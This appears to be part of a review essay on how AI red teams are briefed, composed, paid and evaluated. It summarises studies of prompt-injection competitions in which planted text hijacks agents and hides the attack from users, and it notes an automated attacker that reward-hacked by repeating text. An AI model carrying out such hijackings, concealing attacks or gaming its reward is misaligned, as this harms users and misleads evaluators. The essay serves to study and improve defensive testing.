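All the attackers were models, although the instructions had been written for people. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes badly misinterpreted them. The paper prints sample prompts from before the refinement step, and some that were meant to violate copyright ask for the first page of the US Constitution and a stanza of Poe's "The Raven", both in the public domain. Another sample prompt just asks for an explanation of climate change. A person would probably have understood the task. People also lack the safety training that a definition of harm could trigger in a model, so definitions may well affect human testers differently. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations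 cannot replace research with human participants.

The same samples contain the best evidence for the study's conclusion. For physical harm, instructions based on Gray Swan's text for penetration testers led the attacker to write prompts about roof hatches, electrical rooms and smart locks. Instructions based on Anthropic's text led the same attacker to ask about bombs, burglary and chemical weapons. These are only a few printed samples, and the study did not count how many kinds of harm each text led to, but they are more direct evidence of coverage than the success rates.

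Instructions limit where testers look, so if nobody asked them to look for a harm, finding no cases of it is weak evidence that the system doesn't produce it. Success rates from exercises with different instructions are also hard to compare. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them along the thirteen dimensions if the full text would help attackers. This is good advice and takes little effort to follow. Instructions alone don't decide the result, though, since testers can only find failures that the system has.

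### Narrow and open briefs given to people

A narrow brief specifies the harm to look for, and perhaps the method, while an open brief leaves those choices to the tester. Whoever writes the brief passes on their own idea of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. A narrow brief written by such a practitioner would lead every tester to overlook the same things.

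Feffer and colleagues cite research on EvalAssist, an IBM tool for writing the criteria an AI judge applies, as a warning against briefs that are too narrow or too broad. In *EvalAssist* (2024), Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues studied how people use the tool for particular evaluation tasks, and a later description, *EvalAssist* (2025), summarises the team's user research. Some users fitted their criteria too closely to a single example, while others wrote definitions so vague that the judging model had to infer what the key terms meant. Because these users were judging outputs rather than attacking a system, the research shows how briefs go wrong but not how either mistake affects a red team's findings.

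Software design offers a closer test of wording. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) reports two controlled experiments in which people designed software from a list of desired features. When the list called these features requirements, participants produced less original but more practical designs. This is close to a framing effect in the strict sense, because the label changed the result. The researchers suggest presenting desired features more informally and with less certainty.

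If testers react in the same way, a brief worded "find these five harms" will produce more usable reports on those five and fewer unexpected findings than one worded "these five harms may occur, among others". A company that wants to check a known weakness may reasonably prefer the first. Structure can also widen a search if designed to, as Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) report of instructions that assign testers different combinations of risks. With an open brief that assigns no areas, ten testers may all start with the same obvious one.

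Studies of medical staff show how much people can overlook when they are busy with another task. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. A tester who reads the email assistant's replies for insults could similarly overlook a leaked address.

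A broader task does not necessarily solve this. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a survey in which 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees answered questions about patients due for surgery. One patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 participants reported it. Experience made little difference. The participants were considering whole cases rather than looking for one kind of abnormality, but most still missed something they had no reason to expect. Testers with an open brief may likewise report any problem, but they won't necessarily notice it.

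People may also resist a brief in ways that a model would not. Feffer and colleagues mention earlier research in which people's expertise affected how they interpreted and questioned a frame. Gray Swan told its professionals to work as they normally would, which many might have done under any instructions. Telling people to be creative, as Anthropic did, helps in some studies, but the effect varies with the task and the other instructions.

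### Fixation on examples

A brief can narrow a search just by including an example. Design researchers call this fixation, a tendency to reproduce features of an example even when the task does not require them. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes the experiment by Jansson and Smith that first demonstrated fixation in design. Half the participants saw a picture of a sample design before they started, and the other half read only the problem. Those who saw the sample reproduced its features unusually often, and the result held across four design problems.

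Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and drew on fewer categories, but their ideas were also more novel. For a red team, this would mean more inventive attacks on a smaller part of the system. The findings also suggest that examples could raise the success rate, as they seemed to in the experiment with models, while reducing coverage. Feffer and colleagues did not count distinct failures, so their results cannot rule this out.

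Crowd workers who write text show a similar effect, and their work is closer to red teaming than product design is. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined datasets built by paying people to write items such as test questions. The study looked for repeated phrases, usually two to four words long, in the instructions' examples, and then for the same phrases in what the workers wrote. Workers repeated these patterns in their own items. Its researchers think they underestimated the problem, since they tracked only the most common pattern in each set of instructions and did not count paraphrases.

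When a brief includes an example of a failure, testers may copy its target and miss other kinds of failure. Suppose the brief for an email assistant describes it forwarding an invoice to a stranger. Testers may then try receipts, contracts and payslips, but never check whether the assistant deletes a calendar. Copying the example's wording would not matter much if the prompts still exposed different failures.

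Without examples, though, an inexperienced tester may not understand what counts as a finding. The kind of example probably matters. *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) proposes that some examples restrict people's ideas while others stimulate them. An example from outside the obvious category might therefore lead testers to search more widely. For the email assistant, that could be a polite and accurate reply that reveals to a colleague that the user is looking for another job.

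A company can also ask testers to write down their own ideas before it shows them any examples. The examples then cannot influence that first list, and testers who are stuck still get help afterwards. We don't yet know whether this finds more distinct failures. A simple experiment could test it by giving human testers the same system and the same amount of time, assigning the briefs at random, and counting distinct failures under a rule fixed in advance.

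## Why a mixed team can find more, and when it does not

The case for a mixed team is that testers differ in which failures they miss, and a team misses a failure only if every member does. So if two teams have equally skilled members, the team whose members miss different things should miss less overall. A company can try to get this variety by giving testers different briefs or by recruiting different people.

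The second premise holds only if testers recognise the failures they see and judges accept correct reports of them. A tester who doesn't recognise that a reply in Korean is abusive, for example, won't report it. "Equally skilled" also needs a more exact definition than it usually gets.

### The chance that both testers miss

The mathematics comes from software engineering, where makers of critical systems sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions won't all fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a probability model to show that independently written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software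 fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to ways of finding faults in a single program, which is the closest case to a red team.

Let $a_i$ be the chance that tester A misses failure $i$, and $b_i$ the chance that tester B misses it. If the two work separately, the chance that both miss it is $a_i b_i$. For a failure picked at random, the chance is the average of that product over all failures, and the definition of covariance gives

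$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

$E[a]$ and $E[b]$ are the testers' average miss rates. The covariance is positive when failures that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. Testers with a positive covariance have correlated misses.

For two testers of the same kind, $a$ and $b$ are equal and the covariance becomes the variance of $a$, which cannot be negative. Unless every failure is equally hard to find, a second tester of the same kind therefore adds less than it would if the two testers' misses were independent. If one tester misses a failure, it is probably a hard one, so a similar tester will probably miss it too, even if the two have never met. For example, a failure that appears only after forty messages is hard for almost anyone to find.

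### Two specialists and a weaker tester

Suppose half of the email assistant's failures are hijackings through hidden text and half are abusive replies. A security engineer misses 20% of the hijackings and 80% of the abusive replies; for a language specialist, those rates are reversed. Each misses 50% of the failures overall, so together they would miss 25% if their misses were independent.

| Who tests | Hijackings missed | Abusive replies missed | All failures missed |
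| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One security engineer | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Two security engineers | 4% | 64% | 34% |
| Engineer and language specialist | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Engineer and weaker tester | 18% | 56% | 37% |

The covariance is +0.09 for the two engineers and −0.09 for the engineer and the language specialist. All three people are equally good on average, but the mixed pair misses less than half as much as the two engineers do.

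The weaker tester in the last row misses 90% of the hijackings and 70% of the abusive replies. This tester complements the engineer, with a covariance of −0.03, but the two together still do worse than two engineers. The product of their average miss rates is 40%, and the negative covariance lowers the pair's miss rate by only three points, to 37%. The weaker tester would have to miss fewer than 62.5% of the abusive replies to be a better partner than a second engineer.

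The best tester to add depends on the size of the team. If the company already has two engineers, adding a third would reduce the share missed from 34% to 26%, while adding the weaker tester would reduce it to about 24%. Two engineers already find 96% of the hijackings, so even a tester who is poor at finding abusive replies would help more than a third engineer.

Whether a mixed team finds more also depends on which failures the system has. If abusive replies made up 90% of failures, two language specialists would miss 10% of all failures and the mixed pair would still miss 16%. In this example, the mixed pair loses its advantage once one kind of failure exceeds 80% of the total. A company may want to give more weight to failures that customers meet more often. Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula still holds with such weights, but caution that two methods that find the same number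 of faults may not improve reliability equally.

They also prove that if two testers of A's kind would together miss exactly as much as two of B's kind, so that $E[a^2] = E[b^2]$, then one of each misses less than either matched pair, unless A and B have identical miss rates. When their miss rates differ, the average of $(a-b)^2$ is positive, and expanding it gives $E[a^2] + E[b^2] > 2E[ab]$.

This guarantee requires more than equal average miss rates. A generalist who misses 45% of the hijackings and 55% of the abusive replies has the same 50% average as the engineer. Two such generalists would miss 25.3% of the failures, while one paired with the engineer would miss 26.5%. The mixed pair does slightly worse because the engineer's skills are very uneven, so how much the engineer adds depends heavily on the partner.

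### Code checkers and functional testers

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test what the program did. After exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 functional testers remained. They searched two simulated programs, each containing eight planted faults of kinds that real contractors had made.

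The two groups missed very different faults. One fault in the second program escaped 15% of the checkers and 94% of the functional testers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the functional testers. From these miss rates Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs would miss:

| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two functional testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
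| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although the functional testers were somewhat weaker on average. It did so on program 1 despite a slightly positive covariance, so a mix can help as long as the testers' misses overlap less than those of two similar people, even if their strengths aren't opposite.

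Nobody in the experiment worked in a pair, so the figures assume that partners would have searched separately. The participants were also students from one discipline, and the two groups differed in what the experimenters had taught them to do. For a red team, this is evidence that people with fairly similar backgrounds can miss different things when they are given different training and tasks. It doesn't show that recruiting people from different backgrounds has the same effect.

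Littlewood and colleagues also estimate that if faults involving train subroutes made up half of a new program's faults, a mixed pair would do slightly worse than two functional testers, missing 19.4% rather than 19.2%. But this estimate treats all faults of one type as equally hard to find, which, they acknowledge, overstates how well two testers of the same kind do. Reweighting the individual faults in their data gives 23.4% for two functional testers and 19.5% for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair would probably still miss fewer.

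### Hong and Page's theorem

A company may also have to choose between varied testers and better ones. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that variety can be the better choice, and people in business, universities and political theory have relied heavily on the result.

In their model, problem solvers look for the best item in a finite set of solutions. Each solver starts from some solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck. The members of a group can then take over from one another, and the group stops only at a solution where all of them are stuck. The theorem has four main assumptions:

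- A solver never makes a solution worse, and starting the same solver again from where it stopped changes nothing.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Hong and Page draw solvers at random from this pool, with repeats allowed. They prove that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a random group beats an equally large group of the top performers from a larger random draw. A random group big enough to contain every kind of solver always reaches the best solution. If the larger draw is big enough, its top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck wherever it does.

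In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because a solver can "move on" to a different solution of equal value, which leaves the group no better off. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this, but the theorem then shows little more than that a group with everyone in it beats many copies of its best member.

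Thompson's example has six distinct solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will very probably include all six, but in 10,000 throws the best solver will come up well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it. Real hiring differs, because an employer choosing fifty people has more than six applicants. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, also objects to the copies and proves a rival theorem, without them, in which ability beats diversity. Romaniega still counts diversity as one important factor among others.

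These objections are right about what the theorem can show, and a company should not use it to justify picking testers at random. The assumption about copies is less odd for automated red teams, since a developer can run the same attacking model 10,000 times. But the repeated tests described earlier showed that a language model's attacks vary from run to run, so even copies of one model are not the perfect duplicates the proof requires.

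### What the simulations add

Hong and Page also ran simulations that did not rely on large numbers of identical solvers. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 on a circle. Each solver had three step lengths, from 1 to 12, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Groups of the ten best solvers reached 92.56 on average, while groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to share the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

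The random groups gained this variety with very little loss of individual ability. In one representative run, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The weaker tester in the email example is much further behind the engineer, so the simulation gives no reason to expect variety to make up for a gap that large.

Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness. Groups that she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found a better explanation, which is that a group's advantage came from the range of methods its members could try between them. Hong and Page's measure compares the step lengths position by position, so 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 count as maximally different even though they contain the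 same steps. Groups that Grim and colleagues built to include as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random ones.

Grim and colleagues also found conditions under which groups of the best performers beat random groups. On Hong and Page's random circle, a solver that does well on one problem is no more likely to do well on the next, so the top scorers are mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues made the circle smoother by giving neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over between problems. Beyond a certain smoothness, groups of top performers did slightly better than random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). Random groups regained the lead when solvers had more step lengths to choose from. Increasing the group size also shifted the advantage from top performers towards more varied groups, much as the weaker tester became useful only once the company had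 two engineers.

A company choosing testers therefore needs to know whether success carries over from one system to another. If the people who found the most failures in the last model also tend to find the most in the next, their record is a good reason to hire them, especially for a small team. If those people were mostly lucky, or all used the same trick, the company should look for testers who would try something else.

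I wouldn't conclude more than this from the simulations. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication and analysis of Hong and Page's models, concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of whether and when diversity beats ability. The models also fit red teaming badly, because their solvers all seek one best solution and agree on what each solution is worth, whereas red teamers look for many separate failures and often disagree about what counts as one. The joint-miss formula is closer to red teamers' task.

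### Different people and different misses

Hong and Page's argument concerns only functional diversity, which is difference in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. They distinguish this from identity diversity, which covers differences in demographic characteristics, culture, ethnicity, training and expertise.

The joint-miss formula has the same limit, because it includes the chances of missing each failure but not age, gender or nationality. Two testers from different continents could miss almost the same failures if they took similar computer science degrees, read the same papers on jailbreaks and learned to try the same twenty attacks. But if one sister writes malware detectors and the other moderates a forum for teenagers, they could miss very different failures.

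Testers from different demographic groups may well miss different things in some cases. A Korean speaker will catch more Korean insults, but not necessarily more hidden commands. Whether a difference in identity or skill changes what testers miss is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of failure. A company may also want a varied team for reasons that don't depend on the formula, such as fairness to the people a failure would hurt.

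One way to find out whether different kinds of testers miss different failures is to give candidates an older version of the system with known failures and record who misses which. The test needs several people of each kind, because one person's hit or miss is not enough to estimate how likely that kind of tester is to find a given failure. It also needs varied failures. If security engineers had found all the known failures, other candidates would look weak and their particular strengths would not show.

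Hong and Page add that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating, and less mutual trust. These problems matter most when testers have to plan attacks together. They should matter less if testers search separately and somebody else combines their reports, which is the arrangement the formula assumes.

### What happens when testers share notes

Shared notes break the assumption that testers search separately. If A's notes influence B, then the chance that both miss failure $i$ is no longer $a_i b_i$. Writing $d_i$ for the difference between the true chance and that product gives a third term:

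$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b) + E[d].$$

Notes can change all three terms. They can lower the average miss rates by making each tester better. But testers who learn from each other become more alike, which raises the covariance. If they start trying the same attacks on the same day, $E[d]$ rises too.

Suppose the security engineer and the language specialist, who together miss 16%, swap notes until each misses 40% of the hijackings and 40% of the abusive replies. Both have improved from an average miss rate of 50%, but if they still search separately, the pair misses $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$, the same as before. If swapping notes also leads them to repeat each other's attempts, so that the specialist misses half of what the engineer misses, the pair misses 20%, which is worse than before the swap. If swapping notes had cut each tester's miss rate to 30% and they still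 searched separately, the pair would have missed only 9%.

The content of the notes probably determines which of these happens. Suppose the engineer gets the assistant to draft a forwarded email but not to send it. The language specialist might know a politer wording that gets the assistant to send it, a failure neither tester would have found alone. This resembles the relay in Hong and Page's model, where each solver starts where another got stuck. Those solvers keep their own methods when they take over, but people who have just read about a promising attack may drop their own ideas and copy it, as designers do with examples.

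If the engineer notes that the calendar is safe after trying only hidden commands there, the specialist may never check how the assistant words a message declining a meeting. A record of what the engineer tried in the calendar and what happened would be more useful, because others could see what remains untested.

Software developers face a similar trade-off when they debug several versions of one program. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood consider how testing can make each version more reliable while making the versions more alike. The comparison with red teams is loose because testers, unlike programs, can read each other's notes.

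As with examples, a sensible compromise is to have testers work alone first, record what they tried and found, and then exchange notes for a second round. The company should keep the records from before the exchange, because without them it can't tell whether two testers found the same failure independently or one of them read about it.

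## Security specialists, subject experts, crowd workers and the public

Only tests on real systems can show whether different kinds of tester miss different failures. A tester's training can affect what they think to try, how often their attempts work, and whether they recognise a failure. Most published exercises measure only how often attempts work, and very few give two kinds of tester the same system.

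### Anthropic's crowd workers

An early exercise at Anthropic shows how much individual testers can differ. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowd workers, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers held short conversations with a chat assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. Their instructions suggested some topics but let them choose, and did not define harm. The researchers randomly assigned workers to twelve versions of the assistant, which differed in size and safety measures, without telling them which they had. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

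About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. These counts don't measure skill. To estimate it, the researchers had a model score the assistant's most harmful reply in each conversation and compared workers on that score. Some workers were particularly effective by this measure.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the effective workers got weaker versions of the assistant, but they may have picked easier topics. Among the common topics, attempts to get help with lying, cheating and similar misconduct succeeded relatively often, so a worker who favoured those topics could look more skilled than one who kept trying to elicit slurs. The scoring model also learned what counts as harmful from workers' choices between pairs of replies, and the busiest workers probably made most of those choices.

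The uneven effort did not distort the study's comparison of safety measures, since the main results did not change significantly when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the busiest workers and for differences in skill. Randomly assigning testers to systems tends to even out differences between testers, but it does not improve coverage if every tester misses the same attacks.

The workers left much untested. Reviewers labelled the topics of 1,000 conversations and found that discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct and bullying were the most common, while child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking and terrorism came up less often. The labels include failed attempts, so the assistant's refusals don't directly explain the difference. Anthropic had encouraged workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This is a reasonable protection, but it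 probably means the most distressing harms get the least testing.

The researchers also saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. They think a group with more subject experts might have tried some. Informal tests inside Anthropic found role-play attacks, which do not appear in the published data. This is the closest thing in the study to a comparison of crowd workers with specialists, but it is a weak one because the paper doesn't say how long the internal testers spent or how many attacks they tried.

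Crowd workers were also unreliable at recognising failures. When three reviewers rated the same conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether some workers knew enough chemistry to tell if instructions for making a bomb or a drug would work.

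Testers who are poor at recognizing failures can overcount them as well as undercount them. In one group of 916 attacks, testers asked the assistant for people's personal information. The researchers checked some of the addresses it gave and found that it had made them up. A worker who couldn't check might report a privacy leak that never happened.

### Open competitions

Much of the more recent evidence comes from competitions that anyone can enter. Gray Swan runs a series of them with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition whose instructions Feffer and colleagues later reused in their framing experiment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one in which participants could attack only by planting text in material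 that an agent would read. They usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack to the user.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length | One month | Three weeks |
| Targets | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
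| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Neither competition compared security specialists with other people under controlled conditions. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants' red-teaming experience varied. Contributions followed a Pareto distribution, in which a small share of people account for a large share of the total, and the researchers warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

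The reusable attacks show this influence most clearly. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical texts that had succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four people each wrote a whole group alone, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest group was 63 attacks by one person, which between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

A company couldn't have just hired those four people and skipped the competition, because it wouldn't have known beforehand who they were. Suppose one person in 100 would think of a particular attack. A randomly chosen team of ten has about a 10% chance of including such a person ($1 - 0.99^{10}$), while a crowd of 464 has a 99% chance. A large competition can therefore be worth running even if most entrants contribute nothing new.

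The number of successes is a poor measure of how many distinct failures the crowd found. Thirteen models and 41 scenarios make at most 533 combinations, so 8,648 successes means an average of at least 16 for each combination that anyone broke. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted again. Successes on each model also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, but distinct failures could not keep rising at that rate because participants would eventually run out of new ones.

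The share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked comes closer to measuring coverage. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Successful attacks also differ in how much they reveal. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the winning attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who breaks a hard target has probably found a more general weakness, but that success counts the same as any other in a simple total.

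Participants' results also depended on which attacks they chose to try. In the 2025 competition, attacks planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The two routes were used in partly different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure how much more effective planting is. Still, a mediocre attacker who planted attacks could easily have outscored a better one who typed them directly.

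Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them.

### What a subject expert adds

Participants in these competitions rarely needed medical or legal knowledge to recognise a successful attack. In 39 of the 41 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A wrong answer is harder to spot. If a hospital's chatbot recommends a dose that is safe for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease, a security engineer may read the reply as helpful. A pharmacist would probably notice the mistake, and would also be more likely to ask the chatbot about kidney disease.

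The chance that a tester finds this failure is the product of three chances:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{asks}) \times P(\text{gets the bad answer} \mid \text{asks}) \times P(\text{recognises it} \mid \text{gets it}).$$

With invented but plausible figures, the engineer and the pharmacist might compare like this:

| Arrangement | Asks | Gets the bad answer | Recognises it | Finds the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
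| Engineer alone | 10% | 60% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Pharmacist alone | 60% | 40% | 90% | 21.6% |
| Engineer asks, pharmacist reads the replies | 10% | 60% | 90% | 5.4% |
| Engineer works from the pharmacist's list of questions | 60% | 60% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Engineer works from the list, pharmacist reads the replies | 60% | 60% | 90% | 32.4% |

In this example, the engineer is the better attacker but finds almost nothing alone. A company that brings in clinicians only to mark other people's transcripts finds a quarter of what the pharmacist would find unaided, because the engineer seldom asks the right question. The two find the most when the pharmacist helps both to choose the questions and to mark the answers. The ranking would change for attacks that hijack the model through hidden text, because the engineer would know what to try and a program could confirm the result.

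The argument for using clinicians as red teamers is much stronger than the evidence about them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews exercises that include two from 2025, one on ChatGPT in medicine and one on language models for healthcare, but the paper's own experiment did not vary testers' expertise.

A count of unsafe answers that clinicians found would not settle the matter either, because security testers might have found the same ones. A better study would give clinicians and security testers the same medical chatbot and number of hours, and have independent clinicians read every transcript. The researchers could then see which topics each group raised, how often the chatbot answered dangerously, and how many of the dangerous answers each group reported. These measurements correspond to the three chances in the formula, so a company would know which of them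 its own testers needed help with.

Experts can overlook problems they aren't looking for, like the radiologists who missed the gorilla on lung scans. A cardiologist may check a chatbot's advice about heart drugs closely but not notice that it has also revealed a stranger's test results. Experts may also write questions in correct medical language, whereas patients describe symptoms vaguely or get drug names wrong. If the chatbot fails mostly on vague questions, patients may trigger the failure more often than clinicians, even though clinicians are better at recognising it.

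A company can't rely on published attack prompts to supply expertise its testers lack. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people about making and reusing these prompts, and all of them had computer science backgrounds. Only seven described their focus as safety or security. Of the 107 published datasets and code collections the researchers identified, 73 came from universities, either alone or with companies.

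### Public exercises

Some critics think a developer's own team is badly placed to achieve coverage, however skilled it is. Besides the preference for the developer's own categories of harm, Kennedy and colleagues repeat the criticisms that in-house testers know too much about the system and the test to be properly blinded, and that they are not diverse enough. Kennedy and colleagues propose opening red teaming to the public, with a government body as partner. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that organised the exercises they describe, so they aren't neutral judges of the idea.

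In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise alongside a pilot by NIST. It was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. Participants attacked three language models in three roles. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from the film and television assistant mentioned earlier.

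The organisers then chose testers from the top 30 scorers for a three-day event at a security conference. The testers worked in two teams, attacking office software from four providers and looking for harms in six categories. A third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, covered nine countries and languages.

These exercises show that large public red teams are feasible, but not that they find failures that in-house teams miss. Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team on the same models, or report how many failures the public found. Public testers may find failures that in-house teams miss. A frequent traveller, for instance, could notice that a suggested connection is impossible when a software engineer would not. To test this, an organiser would need to run both groups under the same conditions and count the failures that only one of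 them found.

The exercises also gave the public little freedom to choose which harms to look for. NIST had defined the three tasks, and the conference event used categories from an existing list of AI risks. However, the organisers asked the conference teams to assess that list, which might reveal gaps in it.

Choosing finalists by score could reduce coverage further. If the scoring favoured quick success at one kind of task, the 30 top scorers may have had similar skills. A company that wants a small team from a large public exercise could instead pick the people whose findings overlap least. This could include someone who reported only two failures, if nobody else found them.

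### People against automated attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested human and automated attackers on the same 29 scenarios, which paired tasks from AgentDojo with various models and defences. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online competition to plant instructions that would hijack AI agents. The automated attacker was a search program that used one language model to rewrite earlier attacks and another to score the results, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

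| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- |
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The two other participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The crowd clearly beat the search program, but it had a large advantage because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and one success was enough to count it as broken. The program had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect the program to do much better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot from run to run. The comparison with individuals is fairer in this respect. The best person beat the program by six percentage points, but that is only about two scenarios, and the program beat the other two people who attempted every scenario.

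Even this comparison is rough, because people spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios and had a harder goal than the search did. They had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the search had to achieve only the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues say the results would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

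People broke all 29 scenarios, so the search could not add to the total. It may still have found different weaknesses within some scenarios, which this measure would not show. A company would benefit from knowing which weaknesses only an automated attacker finds and which only its people find.

Human and automated attacks are also becoming harder to tell apart, so results credited to human attackers may include a good deal of automated work. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some entrants in their competition may have used scripts to submit attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), which analyses attacks on a testing platform called Crucible, reports that attackers increasingly use automation to carry out familiar techniques at scale.

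Automated attackers are starting to work more like people. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that can try an attack on the target, see the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. Its developers tested it in an environment from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. If more developers reuse such environments, comparing human and automated attackers should become easier, provided that the models and the number of tries also match.

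### What pay and prizes encourage

Testers respond to what an organiser pays for. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked. Some saved time by asking for an insult for one group after another, changing only a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues call these attacks low quality but acknowledge that the payment method encouraged them.

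Prizes for success create a different problem, because they can reward testers for repeating an attack that already works. If an organiser pays $100 per successful attack, team A from the earlier example earns $9,000 for exploiting one failure 90 times, while team B earns $1,200 for 12 attacks that expose nine failures. If the organiser instead pays $1,000 per distinct failure, team A earns $1,000 and team B earns $9,000. The total cost is almost the same, but repeating an attack no longer earns anything extra.

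*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists prizes in the 2025 competition for total successes, quantity and speed, as well as for being first to break a target. Prizes for first breaks reward new findings, while those for totals and quantity favour people who have found a reliable trick and the time to apply it widely.

Nasr and colleagues tried to encourage innovation by rewarding short attacks. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the shortest successful entry in each challenge won $200. The rewards may have led to some new ideas, but they also gave participants a reason to keep shortening attacks on scenarios that somebody had already broken.

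Testers who are paid only for new failures may present one failure as several, and they have no financial reason to check each other's findings. Evaluators might do better to pay most of the money for the first report of a failure and a little for confirming it, and to publish the rule for merging duplicates beforehand.

Automated attackers exploit badly chosen rewards, much as the crowd workers did with their template. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the same text many times, a form of reward hacking that showed almost nothing about the defence under test.

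Self-selection affects results even when the prizes are well designed, because people decide whether to enter and what to attempt. Dziemian and colleagues limited one form of self-selection by hiding the models' names and varying which model appeared first. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Participants could still choose their scenarios and switch whenever they liked.

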